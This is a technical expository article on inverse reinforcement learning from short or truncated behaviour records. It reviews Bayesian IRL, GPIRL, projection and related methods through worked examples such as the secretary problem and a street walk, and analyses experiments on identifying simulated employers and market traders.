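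| 10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

At position 10, the employer seems to prefer accepting, although accepting wins only one search in eight and waiting could win more than one in three. Even taking the next candidate after position 10 would win 27% of the time. The apparent preference has the wrong sign at every position from 4 to 29. These positions matter most because the third candidate appears by position 29 in about 83% of searches.

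The inference goes wrong differently in position 2, where the employer always rejects because the candidate can only be the second. H is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. With a finite sample, the observer would infer that the employer has some large dislike of accepting, and the inferred dislike would grow with more data.

The employer only wants to hire the best applicant and is following a poor rule. But the apparent preferences suggest someone who strongly dislikes hiring the second applicant, has no preference about the third, and becomes steadily keener to stop after that. An observer might well attribute them to boredom with interviewing or a willingness to settle for someone reasonably good.

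Discounting changes the result little. If the observer weights each step at 0.95 times the one before, H becomes 0.95H, because in any given position the third candidate comes one step later than the second would have. The matching probability in position 10 then falls from 0.73 to 0.72.

### How the successive non-candidate rule compares

The same method gives a matching policy for the successive non-candidate rule. These are the probabilities of accepting for k = 2, next to those for the third candidate.

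| Position | Successive non-candidate rule, k = 2 | Accept the third candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The probabilities for the successive non-candidate rule rise from 0 to 0.93 within six positions, so in the small model it would look much like a cutoff rule that rejects the first four applicants, applied with occasional errors. Position is a fairly good substitute for the run of non-candidates the employer is tracking, because long runs become more common as a search goes on.

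Position is a much worse substitute for the number of candidates. For the other rule, the probability is 0.50 in position 3 but only 0.83 in position 80, because the number of candidates varies widely between searches of the same length. Some searches have produced only two candidates after dozens of interviews. The small model cannot express either rule, but it comes much closer to one than to the other.

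### What whole searches still reveal

The matching Markov policy makes each decision as often as the rule does, but not in the same combinations. Suppose the candidates are in positions 1, 3 and 5. An employer who takes the third candidate always rejects the first two and accepts the one in position 5. The Markov policy also rejects the candidate in position 1, but it rejects the one in position 3 with probability 0.50 and, if it reaches position 5, accepts there with probability 0.65. It therefore hires the third candidate with probability only 0.32. Half the time it hires the candidate in position 3, and in the remaining cases it continues past position 5.

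In searches with 80 applicants, the matching policy hires the second candidate about 30% of the time, which the real employer never does unless that candidate is the last applicant. The matching policy also often rejects two candidates in a row after the first applicant, which the real employer never does. An observer comparing the two explanations could therefore tell them apart quite quickly. On average, each complete search by the real employer multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about 2.4, so five searches would typically give odds of around 80 to 1.

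The employer and the matching policy also behave differently if the applicants stop arriving in random order. Suppose each applicant is better than the last, so that everyone is a candidate. The employer still hires the third, but the matching policy does so only half the time. The policy's probabilities are averages over the histories that random order produces, so they no longer describe the employer when the order changes. An observer who used the policy to predict the employer's behaviour in new conditions could be badly wrong, even if the policy had matched every frequency in the old ones.

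To use this evidence, the observer needs at least two decisions from the same search and a model that relates them. If the observer sees each search only at a single position chosen in advance, and records only whether there is a candidate and what the employer does, the rule and its match produce exactly the same distribution of results. Observing more searches this way would not help distinguish them.

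## Estimating a reward from a few observed steps

Even if a richer state space can express an agent's rule, the observer still has to estimate the reward, often from a record that ends before the agent reaches its goal. Ending early does more harm to methods that add up the states an agent visits, because it can make their totals wrong, than to methods that compare each action with its alternatives, which lose some evidence.

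### From actions to a posterior

Bayesian IRL treats the observed actions as evidence about an unknown reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and that its policy does not change with time or depend on earlier actions and observations. The second assumption lets them treat each step as a separate piece of evidence, but it does not hold for an employer whose decisions depend on how many candidates she has already seen.

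The observer starts with the data D, a list of states and actions (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), and picks a candidate reward R. The next step is to solve the MDP with that reward, as if planning on the agent's behalf, which gives the action values Q(s,a). A Boltzmann-rational agent with these values would choose action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost never makes a mistake.

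Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed steps gives the likelihood of the data under R. The observer also needs a prior, P(R), which is the probability of R before seeing any data. The posterior probability of R is proportional to the product of the two:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The observer repeats the calculation for every candidate reward and scales the results to add up to 1.

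The denominator in the Boltzmann formula changes with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and leave it out when they prove that their sampling algorithm converges quickly. Without it, a reward that is equally high in every state would fit any data best, although it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Qiao and Beling keep the denominator in their version.

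Most problems have too many possible rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the posterior by taking random steps through the space of rewards. Solving the MDP again at every step would be slow, so their algorithm stores the best policy so far and replans only when a step makes some other action better.

### Three steps along a street

Suppose a person is walking along a street of nine squares, numbered 0 to 8, with a bakery at square 0 and a bookshop at square 8. Each step takes them one square left or right, and the walk ends at either shop. The observer assumes the reward is either 10 for reaching the bookshop and nothing for the bakery, or the reverse. The discount factor is 0.9 and β is 1.

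The observer sees the person go right from squares 4, 5 and 6. The record then stops, one square short of the bookshop.

If the person wants the bookshop, going right from square 6 leaves one more step before the reward, so Q is 10 × 0.9 = 9. Going left adds two steps, so Q is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The other values follow in the same way.

| Square | Wants bookshop: Q right, Q left | Chance of going right | Wants bakery: Q right, Q left | Chance of going right |
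|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.29, 5.90 | 0.80 | 5.90, 7.29 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 8.10, 6.56 | 0.82 | 5.31, 6.56 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 9.00, 7.29 | 0.85 | 4.78, 5.90 | 0.25 |

The likelihood of all three steps is 0.558 for the bookshop and 0.011 for the bakery, a ratio of about 51 to 1. The posterior probability of the bookshop is 98% if the observer thought the two equally likely beforehand, and 85% if the observer thought the bakery nine times as likely.

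The record ends before the person reaches the bookshop, but this does not bias the result. Each Q already accounts for the rest of the walk, because the observer computed Q by planning to the end. A shorter record only means fewer factors in the product.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on β. If β were 2, the same three steps would favour the bookshop by about 2,000 to 1. Doubling both rewards would have the same effect, so the observer cannot tell from these choices whether the person cares more about the rewards or chooses more carefully.

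### What the prior decides

A third candidate values the bookshop at 10 and the bakery at 7. From squares 4, 5 and 6 this person would also do best to go right, and to turn round after a mistaken step to the left. All six values of Q are therefore the same as for someone who wants only the bookshop, and so is the likelihood. The posterior odds between the two would equal the prior odds even if we watched the same walk a thousand times.

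Where an observed walk starts can matter more than how many steps it contains. A walk from square 2 would help tell the two people apart. The person who likes both shops would lean towards the bakery, which is worth 6.3 to them from there, against 5.9 for the bookshop, while the other person would lean towards the bookshop.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior to fit the problem. A uniform prior over a fixed range suits an observer who knows nothing about the reward. A Gaussian or Laplace prior is better if most states probably have a reward close to zero. For a task with a few goals, they propose a beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, so that each state's reward is probably either high or very low. They also built a prior for adventure games that makes related rewards likely for states that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked.

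Methods without an explicit prior may still imply one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the agent is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

An observer could also learn a prior from related tasks, for example by recording where other people on the street usually end up. This would help with typical people, but it would also pull the estimate for an unusual person towards what is usual, most strongly when the record is short.

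The number of explanations grows once the observer allows for mistaken beliefs and biases. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

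### Preferences with a smooth reward

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, developed a Bayesian method called GPIRL, in which the reward can depend on the action as well as the state and need not follow any particular formula. (Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use the same name for a different algorithm.)

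GPIRL first turns the record into preferences. If the agent took action a in state s and never took b there, the method assumes that it strictly prefers a. The probability of that preference under a reward R is

P(a preferred to b in s | R) = Φ([Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / (√2 σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula assumes that each action's value has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, so the difference between two values has standard deviation √2 σ.

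If the agent took both a and a′ in the same state s, GPIRL assumes the agent is indifferent between them. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−½[Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)]²), which is highest when the two Q-values are equal.

GPIRL therefore uses which actions the agent took in a state but not how often it took each one. An employer who accepts in a certain position in 73% of searches would look indifferent between accepting and rejecting there, and so would one who accepts in 5%.

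The prior is a Gaussian process. For each action, the rewards in any set of states have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and the covariance between states s and s′ is

k(s,s′) = exp(−½κ‖s − s′‖²)

with some extra variance when s and s′ are the same state. Nearby states thus have similar rewards, and κ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. (Qiao and Beling's printed formula lacks the minus sign, but their description requires it.)

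GPIRL looks for the single most probable reward. It calculates Q as if the agent always continues with the actions already observed, which makes Q a linear function of the rewards. The search is then a convex optimisation problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The method sets κ and σ to the values that make the observed preferences most probable, and it predicts rewards in unseen states from the rewards in nearby states.

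In one test, Qiao and Beling simulated a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to reverse up one slope to gain speed for the other. They gave GPIRL the right action for only half of the states. The car escaped about as quickly with a policy based on the inferred reward as with one based on the true reward.

In the 2012 version of GPIRL, Q covers only the states in the record, so a goal beyond them cannot account for the agent's actions. If the street record contains only squares 4, 5 and 6, GPIRL can fit the walk with a positive reward for going right. That reward would distinguish the person from someone who goes left, but it would not identify the bookshop as the goal.

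### Matching visits instead of actions

The projection method, PROJ, works from totals. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether a car is in the middle lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

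The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), so a policy whose feature expectations are close to the agent's must do almost as well as the agent, whatever the true weights are.

The method starts with an arbitrary policy and sets a running estimate m equal to that policy's feature expectations. It then repeats these steps, where μ_E stands for the agent's own feature expectations:

1. Set the weights to w = μ_E − m, which rewards whatever the agent does more of.
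2. Solve the MDP with the reward w·φ(s) and calculate the feature expectations μ of the resulting policy.
3. Move m to the point closest to μ_E on the line through m and μ.

The method stops when m is close enough to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng point out that it may never find the agent's true reward, because it is designed to perform as well as the agent.

The observer has to estimate μ_E from the record, and stopping early makes that estimate much less accurate. Abbeel and Ng calculate that cutting trajectories off after H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps adds an error of at most ε. With one feature for each state and a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all steps add up to 20, and keeping the error below 1 takes 59 steps. A six-step record covers only 26% of the total weight.

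The street example shows what can go wrong. The recorded states are squares 4, 5 and 6, with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Suppose the starting policy is to walk left all the way to the bakery. The first reward is 0.9 for square 5, 0.81 for square 6, zero for the bookshop and negative for everything left of square 4. The best plan for that reward is to pace between squares 5 and 6 forever. Later rounds would correct the pacing, but the bookshop's target remains zero, so any policy that reaches the bookshop counts as a mismatch.

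More trajectories do not remove this error if they all stop equally early. They only reduce random variation, which can be a large problem in its own right. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with k features, a policy within ε of the agent's performance can be found with probability 1 − δ from

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, where m now stands for their number. For a grid of 100 squares with one feature each, a discount factor of 0.95, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 660,000. That many is enough in the worst case, and far fewer may do in practice. The guarantee concerns performance, so even 660,000 full trajectories need not identify the reward.

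### The GridWorld test

Qiao and Beling compared these methods on a 10 by 10 grid. An agent could try to move in any of the four directions or stay put. It made its chosen move with probability 0.65, stayed put with probability 0.15 and moved in a random direction with probability 0.2. They wrote two policies and simulated 200 agents for each, adding random noise so that agents in the same group differed a little.

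They cut every trajectory off after six steps, because agents that reach their destinations are easy to tell apart without IRL. They then inferred a separate reward for each agent and sorted the rewards into two groups with K-means, a standard grouping algorithm. They scored the result by normalized mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the computed groups match the true ones.

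The agents followed Markov policies on the grid, so the MDP could express their behaviour. Any difficulty therefore came from the short, noisy records, not from hidden history. The scores are averages over 100 runs. "Visit totals" means grouping the agents by their feature expectations alone, and "raw steps" means grouping them by the average of their recorded states and actions.

| Trajectories per agent | GPIRL | Projection | Visit totals | Raw steps |
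|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.093 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.775 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.811 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.815 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| 200 | 0.815 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.165 |

If errors were equally common in both groups, a score of 0.815 would mean putting about 97% of agents in the right group. A score of 0.050 would mean about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

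GPIRL was no better than the other methods with four trajectories, or 24 observed steps. Its advantage appeared somewhere between 48 and 96 steps. Qiao and Beling do not explain why the change was so sudden. The score hardly rose after 20 trajectories, perhaps because seeing an agent repeat an action in the same state adds nothing to GPIRL's list of preferences.

Qiao and Beling attribute the failure of projection to trajectories too short to approximate the agent's long-term goal. That is probably part of the reason. Another is that their visit totals record states but not actions. An agent in this grid often ends up somewhere other than where it tried to go, and its actions show what it tried to do. Projection scored almost the same as the visit totals themselves, so turning the totals into a reward seems to have added very little.

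Unlike projection, GPIRL uses actions, allows rewards for actions and assumes that nearby states have similar rewards. The comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

The test also does not show that GPIRL found the agents' goals, because Qiao and Beling started from two policies and had no true rewards to compare with the inferred ones. They note that agents in the two groups might share a goal, such as reaching a destination quickly, but move differently. A reward for walking near the edge of the grid could sort the agents correctly even if no agent had the goal of staying near the edge.

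### Many short records or one long one

The 200 trajectories in GridWorld all came from the same agent. Data about people are more often short snapshots of many individuals, which economists call repeated cross-sections. Steinhardt and Evans argue that these are a poor substitute for panel data, which follow the same person over time.

Their analogy is an opinion poll. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to the candidate and 4% away. Only a record of individual voters could distinguish these cases, because the totals are the same. Similarly, two people who act differently today may have different plans, or they may be at different stages of the same plan.

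Long records of one person exist, but they have gaps. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes online most days. The website records many days of reading, but probably not the exam or the resulting internship that the student is working toward.

In a note introducing the essay, Rohin Shah points out that having only short observations would not be a problem if the observer knew a person's entire policy. If the person's choices depend on history, the observer would need to know what they would do after every possible history, not just in every present situation.

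### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans make a second argument, which applies even to a complete record. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it mispredicts even two days, it does worse than the first model, which has the person's values completely wrong.

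Scoring the models by probability is less strict. Suppose the model without the goal gives the boring task a 99% chance every day, including day 100. The model with the goal then fits the whole record better as long as it gives the right action a chance of more than about 94.6% each day. If the record stops on day 99, it needs more than 99%, because the record leaves out the only day that the model without the goal gets wrong.

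Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that the details of the work would reveal its goal. Someone studying for an exam chooses different topics from someone studying for fun, so the correct model should predict those choices more precisely. This could be decisive over a long record. If the correct model made each day's details 10% more probable than its rival did, the evidence would favour it by more than 12,000 to 1 after 99 days, but by less than 2 to 1 after six.

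Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but doubt that the better explanation always predicts better. They point to language modelling, where linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better. The analogy shows that a model can be right about structure and still predict less accurately on average, but not how often this would happen with human plans. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, though an observer would first have to know which those are.

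### How far ahead to assume the agent looks

Planning requires a discount factor, and the observer usually has to guess it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether it helps to assume that the agent looks less far ahead than it really does. If the agent's true discount factor is γ₀ and the observer uses a lower one, γ, they derive an upper bound on how much worse the learned policy is than the agent's:

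[2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N] + (γ₀ − γ)R_max / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of observed state-action pairs, |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest possible reward. |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward at the assumed discount factor γ. When γ is zero, |Π| is 1, and as γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal for some reward.

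The first term measures overfitting. If an observer assumes that the agent is far-sighted, they can explain almost any handful of actions by a distant goal, and that explanation may be wrong about every unobserved state. The second term measures the error from planning with the wrong discount factor. Raising γ makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best γ is an intermediate value.

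The bound is too loose to constrain actual losses much. With 100 states, 100 observed pairs, a true discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it never falls below 99% of the largest possible loss, even if |Π| is only 1. It also assumes that the observed states are spread randomly over the whole space, which isn't true of the states in a few short walks from the same starting point. The part of the proof about the reward shows only that some reward consistent with the data is close to the true one. This holds even with no data, since every reward is then consistent, including the true one, but an algorithm would have no way to identify it.

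The experiments are more informative. Xu and colleagues tested two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the agent's. The best assumed discount factor was below 0.99 for every kind of grid and every amount of data. To choose a discount factor, they set aside a fifth of the data, tried 20 values on the rest and kept the one that best predicted the held-out fifth. This worked nearly as well as choosing with full knowledge of the agent's policy.

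The best discount factor was high with very little data, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again, so the results do not support always looking less far ahead when data are scarcer. Xu and colleagues suggest that when most states are unseen, a far-sighted model at least extends the agent's goals to them, and that this benefit outweighs the overfitting. However, their bound implies that a low discount factor is best for very small samples, because the overfitting term is then largest.

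A short horizon can also hide what the agent wants. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 99 days away has a weight of about 0.00003. An observer who assumed that discount factor would have to explain 99 days of boring work by something closer, such as enjoyment. This explanation might well predict the next day's work better than a far-sighted model. Xu and colleagues measured success by matching actions, so their results cannot show whether the discount factor that predicts best also gives the most accurate reward.

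### Inferring a reward from a single state

The shortest possible record is a single state with no actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows that even this can reveal something about a person's preferences if that person has been living in the environment. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room can infer that the person who walks there every day has been taking care not to break it.

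Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers every sequence of states and actions that could have ended in the state the robot sees. For each candidate reward, it works out how probable each of these pasts would have been, assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational, and adds the probabilities up:

P(final state | R) = Σ P(past, final state | R), summed over all possible pasts

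The best reward is the one that makes the observed state most probable, adjusted for a prior. In one small grid world, the robot saw two apples in a basket that it knew had once been empty, and inferred that the person wanted apples picked. In another, the robot found one of two batteries missing and a toy train still running, and learned to use the remaining battery to keep the train going.

The method can infer so much from one state because the robot starts with an exact model of the environment, including what would have happened without the person, and with features that Shah and colleagues chose by hand. The method infers nothing about choices the person never faced. When the vase was far from the person's usual route, finding it intact was not evidence that the person had taken care to avoid it, and the robot broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it did not know where the person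 had started, because its inference then included routes on which the vase would have been in the way.

The result also depends on how long the robot assumes the person has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain the one or two actions that fit in that time, so the reward remains uncertain. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that survives 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that survives ten. But two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that the person hardly cares about apples.

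Shah and colleagues warn that real people make long, complex plans, and that a robot that assumes too short a past may see only part of a plan and infer a bad reward. They did not know how serious this problem would be outside their small grids. Summing over possible pasts accounts for events that the robot did not see, but it still assumes that the person chooses actions based only on the current state and the time, which excludes someone who picks apples only after walking past the tree three times.

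## What the recovered rewards represent in the secretary experiment

In their second experiment, Qiao and Beling inferred rewards for simulated employers in the secretary problem, many of whom followed rules that the small MDP cannot express. They wanted to know whether the rewards would still help an observer recognise who was making the decisions. Their examples of this task include telling defensive drivers from aggressive ones, who may have the same destination, and spotting a new trading algorithm in a market where nobody expects to learn its exact strategy.

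### Simulated employers

Qiao and Beling simulated employers that followed three rules of thumb from earlier research on people's hiring decisions. Ideally, they write, the experiment would have recognised individual people from their decisions, but the raw records from that research were not available. They note that people's choices tend to look like mixtures of the three rules, so a simulated employer is probably more consistent than a real one.

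Each rule has one parameter, such as the number of non-candidates to wait for. Qiao and Beling started with one value for each group of employers and added Gaussian noise for each member, so employers in the same group differed slightly. Each employer then used its own value throughout a series of random secretary problems. The noise affected only the parameter, so an employer never accepted someone its rule would reject.

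Qiao and Beling used each employer's decisions to infer a vector of rewards for the states of the small MDP, then sorted the employers by these vectors. For comparison, they also sorted the employers by visit totals, as in the GridWorld test.

### Telling rules apart and telling settings apart

With equal numbers of employers from each rule, classifiers trained on labelled examples always identified the rule with 100% accuracy, whether they used rewards or visit totals, so IRL made no difference. The task was probably easier because all the employers had the same parameter value. With a value of 15, for example, one employer rejects 14 applicants and takes the next candidate, another waits for 15 non-candidates in a row, and another waits until 15 candidates have appeared, which almost never happens.

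The harder task was to tell apart employers who followed the same rule with different parameter values. For each rule, Qiao and Beling simulated 100 employers at each of three values and used K-means to sort all 300 into three groups without labels. These are the NMI scores.

| Rule | Sorted by | 1 problem | 41 problems | 91 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Rewards | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
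| Cutoff | Visit totals | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Successive non-candidate | Rewards | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Successive non-candidate | Visit totals | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Candidate count | Rewards | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Candidate count | Visit totals | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Qiao and Beling conclude that IRL helps most when observations are limited. This is true of the cutoff rule, where the advantage of rewards falls from 0.49 after one problem to 0.03 after 91. But for the successive non-candidate rule, the advantage is 0.08 after one problem, rises to 0.43 after 11, and is 0.34 after 91.

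The high score for the successive non-candidate rule is the most surprising result, because no policy in the model can follow that rule. A model can evidently be wrong about how employers decide and still produce rewards that sort them almost perfectly. The exception is the candidate count rule, where the reward scores stay at about 0.65 from 41 problems onwards and the visit totals overtake them at 81 problems.

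### Why the candidate count scores level off

Inexpressibility could explain the difference between the two rules, since the small model approximates the successive non-candidate rule much better. But a rule that the small model can't express still affects the acceptance frequencies in that model. By the same calculation as before, "accept the third candidate" looks like accepting in position 10 with probability 0.73, and "accept the fourth" looks like accepting there with probability 0.44. With enough data, a method that used these frequencies could distinguish the third-candidate rule from the fourth-candidate rule.

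Qiao and Beling's preprint names GPIRL as the method used to recover the rewards. GPIRL ignores these frequencies, so position 10 would show only that employers both accept and reject there under either setting. It could still use position 3, where an employer waiting for the third candidate sometimes accepts and one waiting for the fourth never does. Inexpressibility may therefore make the task harder for GPIRL, but it does not explain why the scores stop at 0.65.

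The parameter values give a simpler explanation. The preprint lists them as 6, 15 and 45 for every rule, while the published paper states only that there were three distinct values. These values are reasonable as cutoffs and run lengths but far too high as candidate counts. Among 80 applicants, a sixth candidate appears in about 36% of searches and a fifteenth in roughly one search in 100,000. Qiao and Beling do not say how many applicants they used, but an average of 15 candidates would require about 1.8 million applicants.

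Employers with values of 15 and 45 would both have rejected every candidate until the last, whom they had to hire. Unless the noise was very large, 200 of the 300 employers behaved identically, so no method could have separated them.

This also predicts the score. Suppose K-means puts those 200 employers in one cluster and, because it has to produce three, splits the other 100 in half. NMI, in the version Qiao and Beling cite, is the information shared by the true groups and the clusters, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies:

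0.637 / √(1.099 × 0.868) = 0.652

With 41 or more problems, the reward scores lie between 0.651 and 0.656. The higher score for visit totals may mean little, because splitting the 100 employers into 15 and 85 would raise NMI to 0.69 without separating the true groups any better.

If the published experiment used the preprint's values, the levelling off mostly results from using K-means to find a difference that did not exist. A fairer test of inexpressibility would use counts that employers often reach, such as three, four and five.

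### A signature or a goal

Qiao's 2012 dissertation, *Machine Approaches to Epistemic Learning with Application to Decision Strategy Recognition*, proposed using inferred rewards "as a signature for decision agents". A signature only has to be similar for agents who decide in the same way and different for agents who don't. So the MDP can describe an employer's thinking poorly and still be useful for turning a list of decisions into a vector. The results for the cutoff and successive non-candidate rules support this claim.

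The NMI of 1.00 shows that the recovered vectors distinguish employers with different cutoffs, but not that they represent what the employers want. Employers with cutoffs of 6, 15 and 45 could all have the same goal of hiring the best applicant. If IRL had recovered that goal, all 300 vectors would have been much the same, K-means would have had only noise to cluster, and NMI would have been close to 0. So if the employers do share that goal, IRL failed to recover it.

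The employers in this experiment were programs that followed a rule, so there was no true reward to compare with the inferred ones. Real employers with different cutoffs might have different goals. Qiao and Beling make the fairly careful claim that rewards can help categorise agents even when an observer has little hope of learning their precise goals.

One way to test whether a reward represents a goal would be to change the circumstances. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that different rewards can produce the same behaviour against one opponent and very different behaviour against another. In the secretary problem, the observer could let employers go back to applicants they had rejected. An employer who wanted the best applicant would then interview everyone before choosing. An employer rewarded for accepting applicants after position 45 would still stop soon after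 that point.

Reward vectors are awkward to compare even as signatures, because potential shaping can change their numbers without changing the best policy, and k-means treats vectors with different numbers as different. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, designed a distance that removes most of this shaping even when the data cover few of the possible transitions. They tested it by identifying agents from their rewards in seven settings, including grid worlds, computer games and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each.

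The distance that accounts for shaping identified agents more accurately than one that ignored it in all 28 comparisons. In a simulated drone battle, accuracy with one IRL method rose from 52.5% to 78.3%. On the hospital records, no distance exceeded 63.3% accuracy with any kind of reward.

Shaping seems to have done little harm in the secretary experiment, where two of the rules scored almost 1. This may be because GPIRL's prior selects the same reward from each equivalent set whenever the data are the same. A better distance measure would not make employers with cutoffs of 6 and 45 look alike, because their policies differ.

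### Identifying traders

Qiao and Beling later applied the method to a real market, where regulators want to know which trading strategies are in use. *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, *Quantitative Finance*, 2015) used a month of order records for the E-Mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an American share index.

Yang and colleagues' MDP has five state variables: the imbalance between buy and sell orders at each of four price levels, and the trader's inventory. Each variable is low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. The actions are placing or cancelling orders at various prices and trading at the market price. They call the model a "surrogate" for the traders' real decision process and acknowledge that a trader's policy may depend on history.

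They took the ten accounts with the highest trading volume and inferred a separate reward for each of 80 two-hour windows per account. A classifier then had to tell the accounts apart, two at a time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time with rewards from GPIRL and 60.4% with rewards from linear IRL, an older method based on Ng and Russell's.

The 96.5% probably overestimates accuracy on new data. Yang and colleagues took two windows each morning and two each afternoon, and the windows in each pair overlapped by an hour. They chose 60 of an account's 80 windows at random for training and tested on the rest. About three quarters of the test windows would therefore have shared an hour of trading with a training window. Linear IRL did much worse with the same overlap, so the overlap alone does not explain GPIRL's success, but a more detailed reward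 could benefit more from it.

The test also identified accounts, which have known labels, rather than strategies, for which Yang and colleagues had no true labels. They compared their reward clusters with an existing classification based on volume and inventory, which gave a consistent label to only 40% of the top ten accounts. Where the two methods disagreed, the researchers decided which was right from charts of each account's daily volume and closing position.

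By that standard, the GPIRL clusters correctly separated three of the ten accounts from the high-frequency traders, while the linear IRL clusters separated only two. In another sample of ten accounts, both methods produced the same groups. GPIRL was therefore much better than linear IRL at recognising accounts, but little or no better at grouping strategies.

*Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) deals with the lack of labels by building a synthetic market in which the researchers know each trader's type. They can therefore measure accuracy, but only for the types of trader they simulated.

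Yang and colleagues also treat the rewards as goals. They describe IRL as an attempt to learn traders' "underlying value propositions", and suggest that regulators could use the rewards to simulate how strategies would interact in a stressed market. Such simulations would require the rewards to predict behaviour in conditions the traders had not yet faced, which neither the classification nor the clustering tested. A reward that captures an account's trading habits in a normal month could identify the account but fail to predict its trading in a crash.

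### Differences that are not differences in reward

Qiao and Beling's method represents every difference between agents as a difference in reward. More recent work allows agents to differ in other ways, which makes it easier to see when a difference in behaviour does not come from a difference in goals.

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) separates what an agent prefers from how randomly it acts. For example, two shoppers may want to reach the same shop, but one walks straight there and the other makes detours. A method that assumes both act equally randomly may infer different goals for them. *TRAIL-IRL* gives each trajectory one of several rewards and one of several "temperatures", which set how random its actions are, and estimates both without labels.

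In tests on a grid of 80 squares, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted new trajectories better than a model with the same number of groups, in which the groups differed only in reward. When trajectories had only ten steps, more training examples improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to classify individual trajectories. Zhu and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable if trajectories are long enough. For two rewards and two temperatures on that grid, the proof requires 639 steps, though fewer may be enough.

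Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Goal Recognition*, infer ability, preferences and beliefs as well as goals. In one of their tests, an agent wants one of two gems and can reach each gem by a safe route or by a shorter one past a monster. A high-ability agent gets past the monster about 90% of the time, and a low-ability agent 50%. An observer who wrongly assumed high ability gave the wrong gem an average probability of 76%, and one who wrongly assumed low ability gave it 70%.

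Inferring ability and goal together helped, but not equally in both cases. The observer gave the right gem a total probability of 81% for the low-ability agent and 50% for the high-ability agent. In the high-ability case, the observer no longer favoured the wrong gem but could not tell which one the agent wanted.

Another test by Mantik and colleagues shows how a method can recognise an agent without inferring its reward. They trained agents that could not distinguish wood from grass, although one material was valuable and the other harmful. The agents' behaviour should not have revealed which was valuable, but the method still gave a confident answer. The researchers explain that it had picked up small accidental differences between the trained policies.

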